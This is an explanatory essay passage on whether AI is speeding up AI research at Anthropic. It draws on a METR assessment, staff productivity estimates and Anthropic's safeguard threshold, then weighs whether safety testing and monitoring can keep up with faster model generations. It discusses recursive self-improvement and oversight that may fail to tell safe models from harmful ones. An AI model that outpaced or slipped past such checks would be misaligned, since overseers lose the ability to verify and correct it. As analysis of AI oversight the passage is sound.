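A slower pace would matter most if AI is already shortening the time between models. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic investigating this. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased internal ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) People remained in control and used the models mainly as research assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

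METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so that other developers wouldn't see confidential information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

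Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect on their own work. In informal polls and interviews, people using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This needn't conflict with the smaller figure above. If staff did 55% of the process 12 times as fast and the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, took as long as before, the whole process would go only twice as fast. But such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial that He and colleagues cite, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had sped them up.

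### Whether oversight can keep up

Anthropic set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its internal AI development. In August it said it didn't believe it had reached that point. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the threshold has already been crossed. METR's estimate of 1.9 is too uncertain to settle the matter, and both could be right, since the estimate is for October, two months after Anthropic's statement. A company may pass this threshold without being sure of it, which makes it a poor trigger for safeguards that take months to build.

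Rodriguez argues that as new generations arrive faster, developers have less time to verify each model before it helps build the next. If safety testing takes two months and a new model arrives every six, testing takes up one-third of the interval. If models arrive every three months, it takes up two-thirds, and if they arrive every month, the laboratory has to test less or wait.

This assumes testing doesn't get faster too. The same models that write code can review it, generate test cases and search for faults, as they did for Bun, and a laboratory can run thousands of copies. If AI doubles the speed of both development and testing, the proportion stays the same. Progress may also slow on its own. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects AI research to become fully automated sooner than he used to, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit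 what automation achieves. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

The hopeful argument is strongest for changes with a clear test of success, like those where AlphaEvolve and Bun succeeded. To check changes to a model's weights, people and models first need tests that can distinguish a safe model from a harmful one, and adding more copies of a reviewer doesn't provide those tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A laboratory can pause to give its reviewers more time, but this helps little if their tests no longer work on the model they are reviewing.
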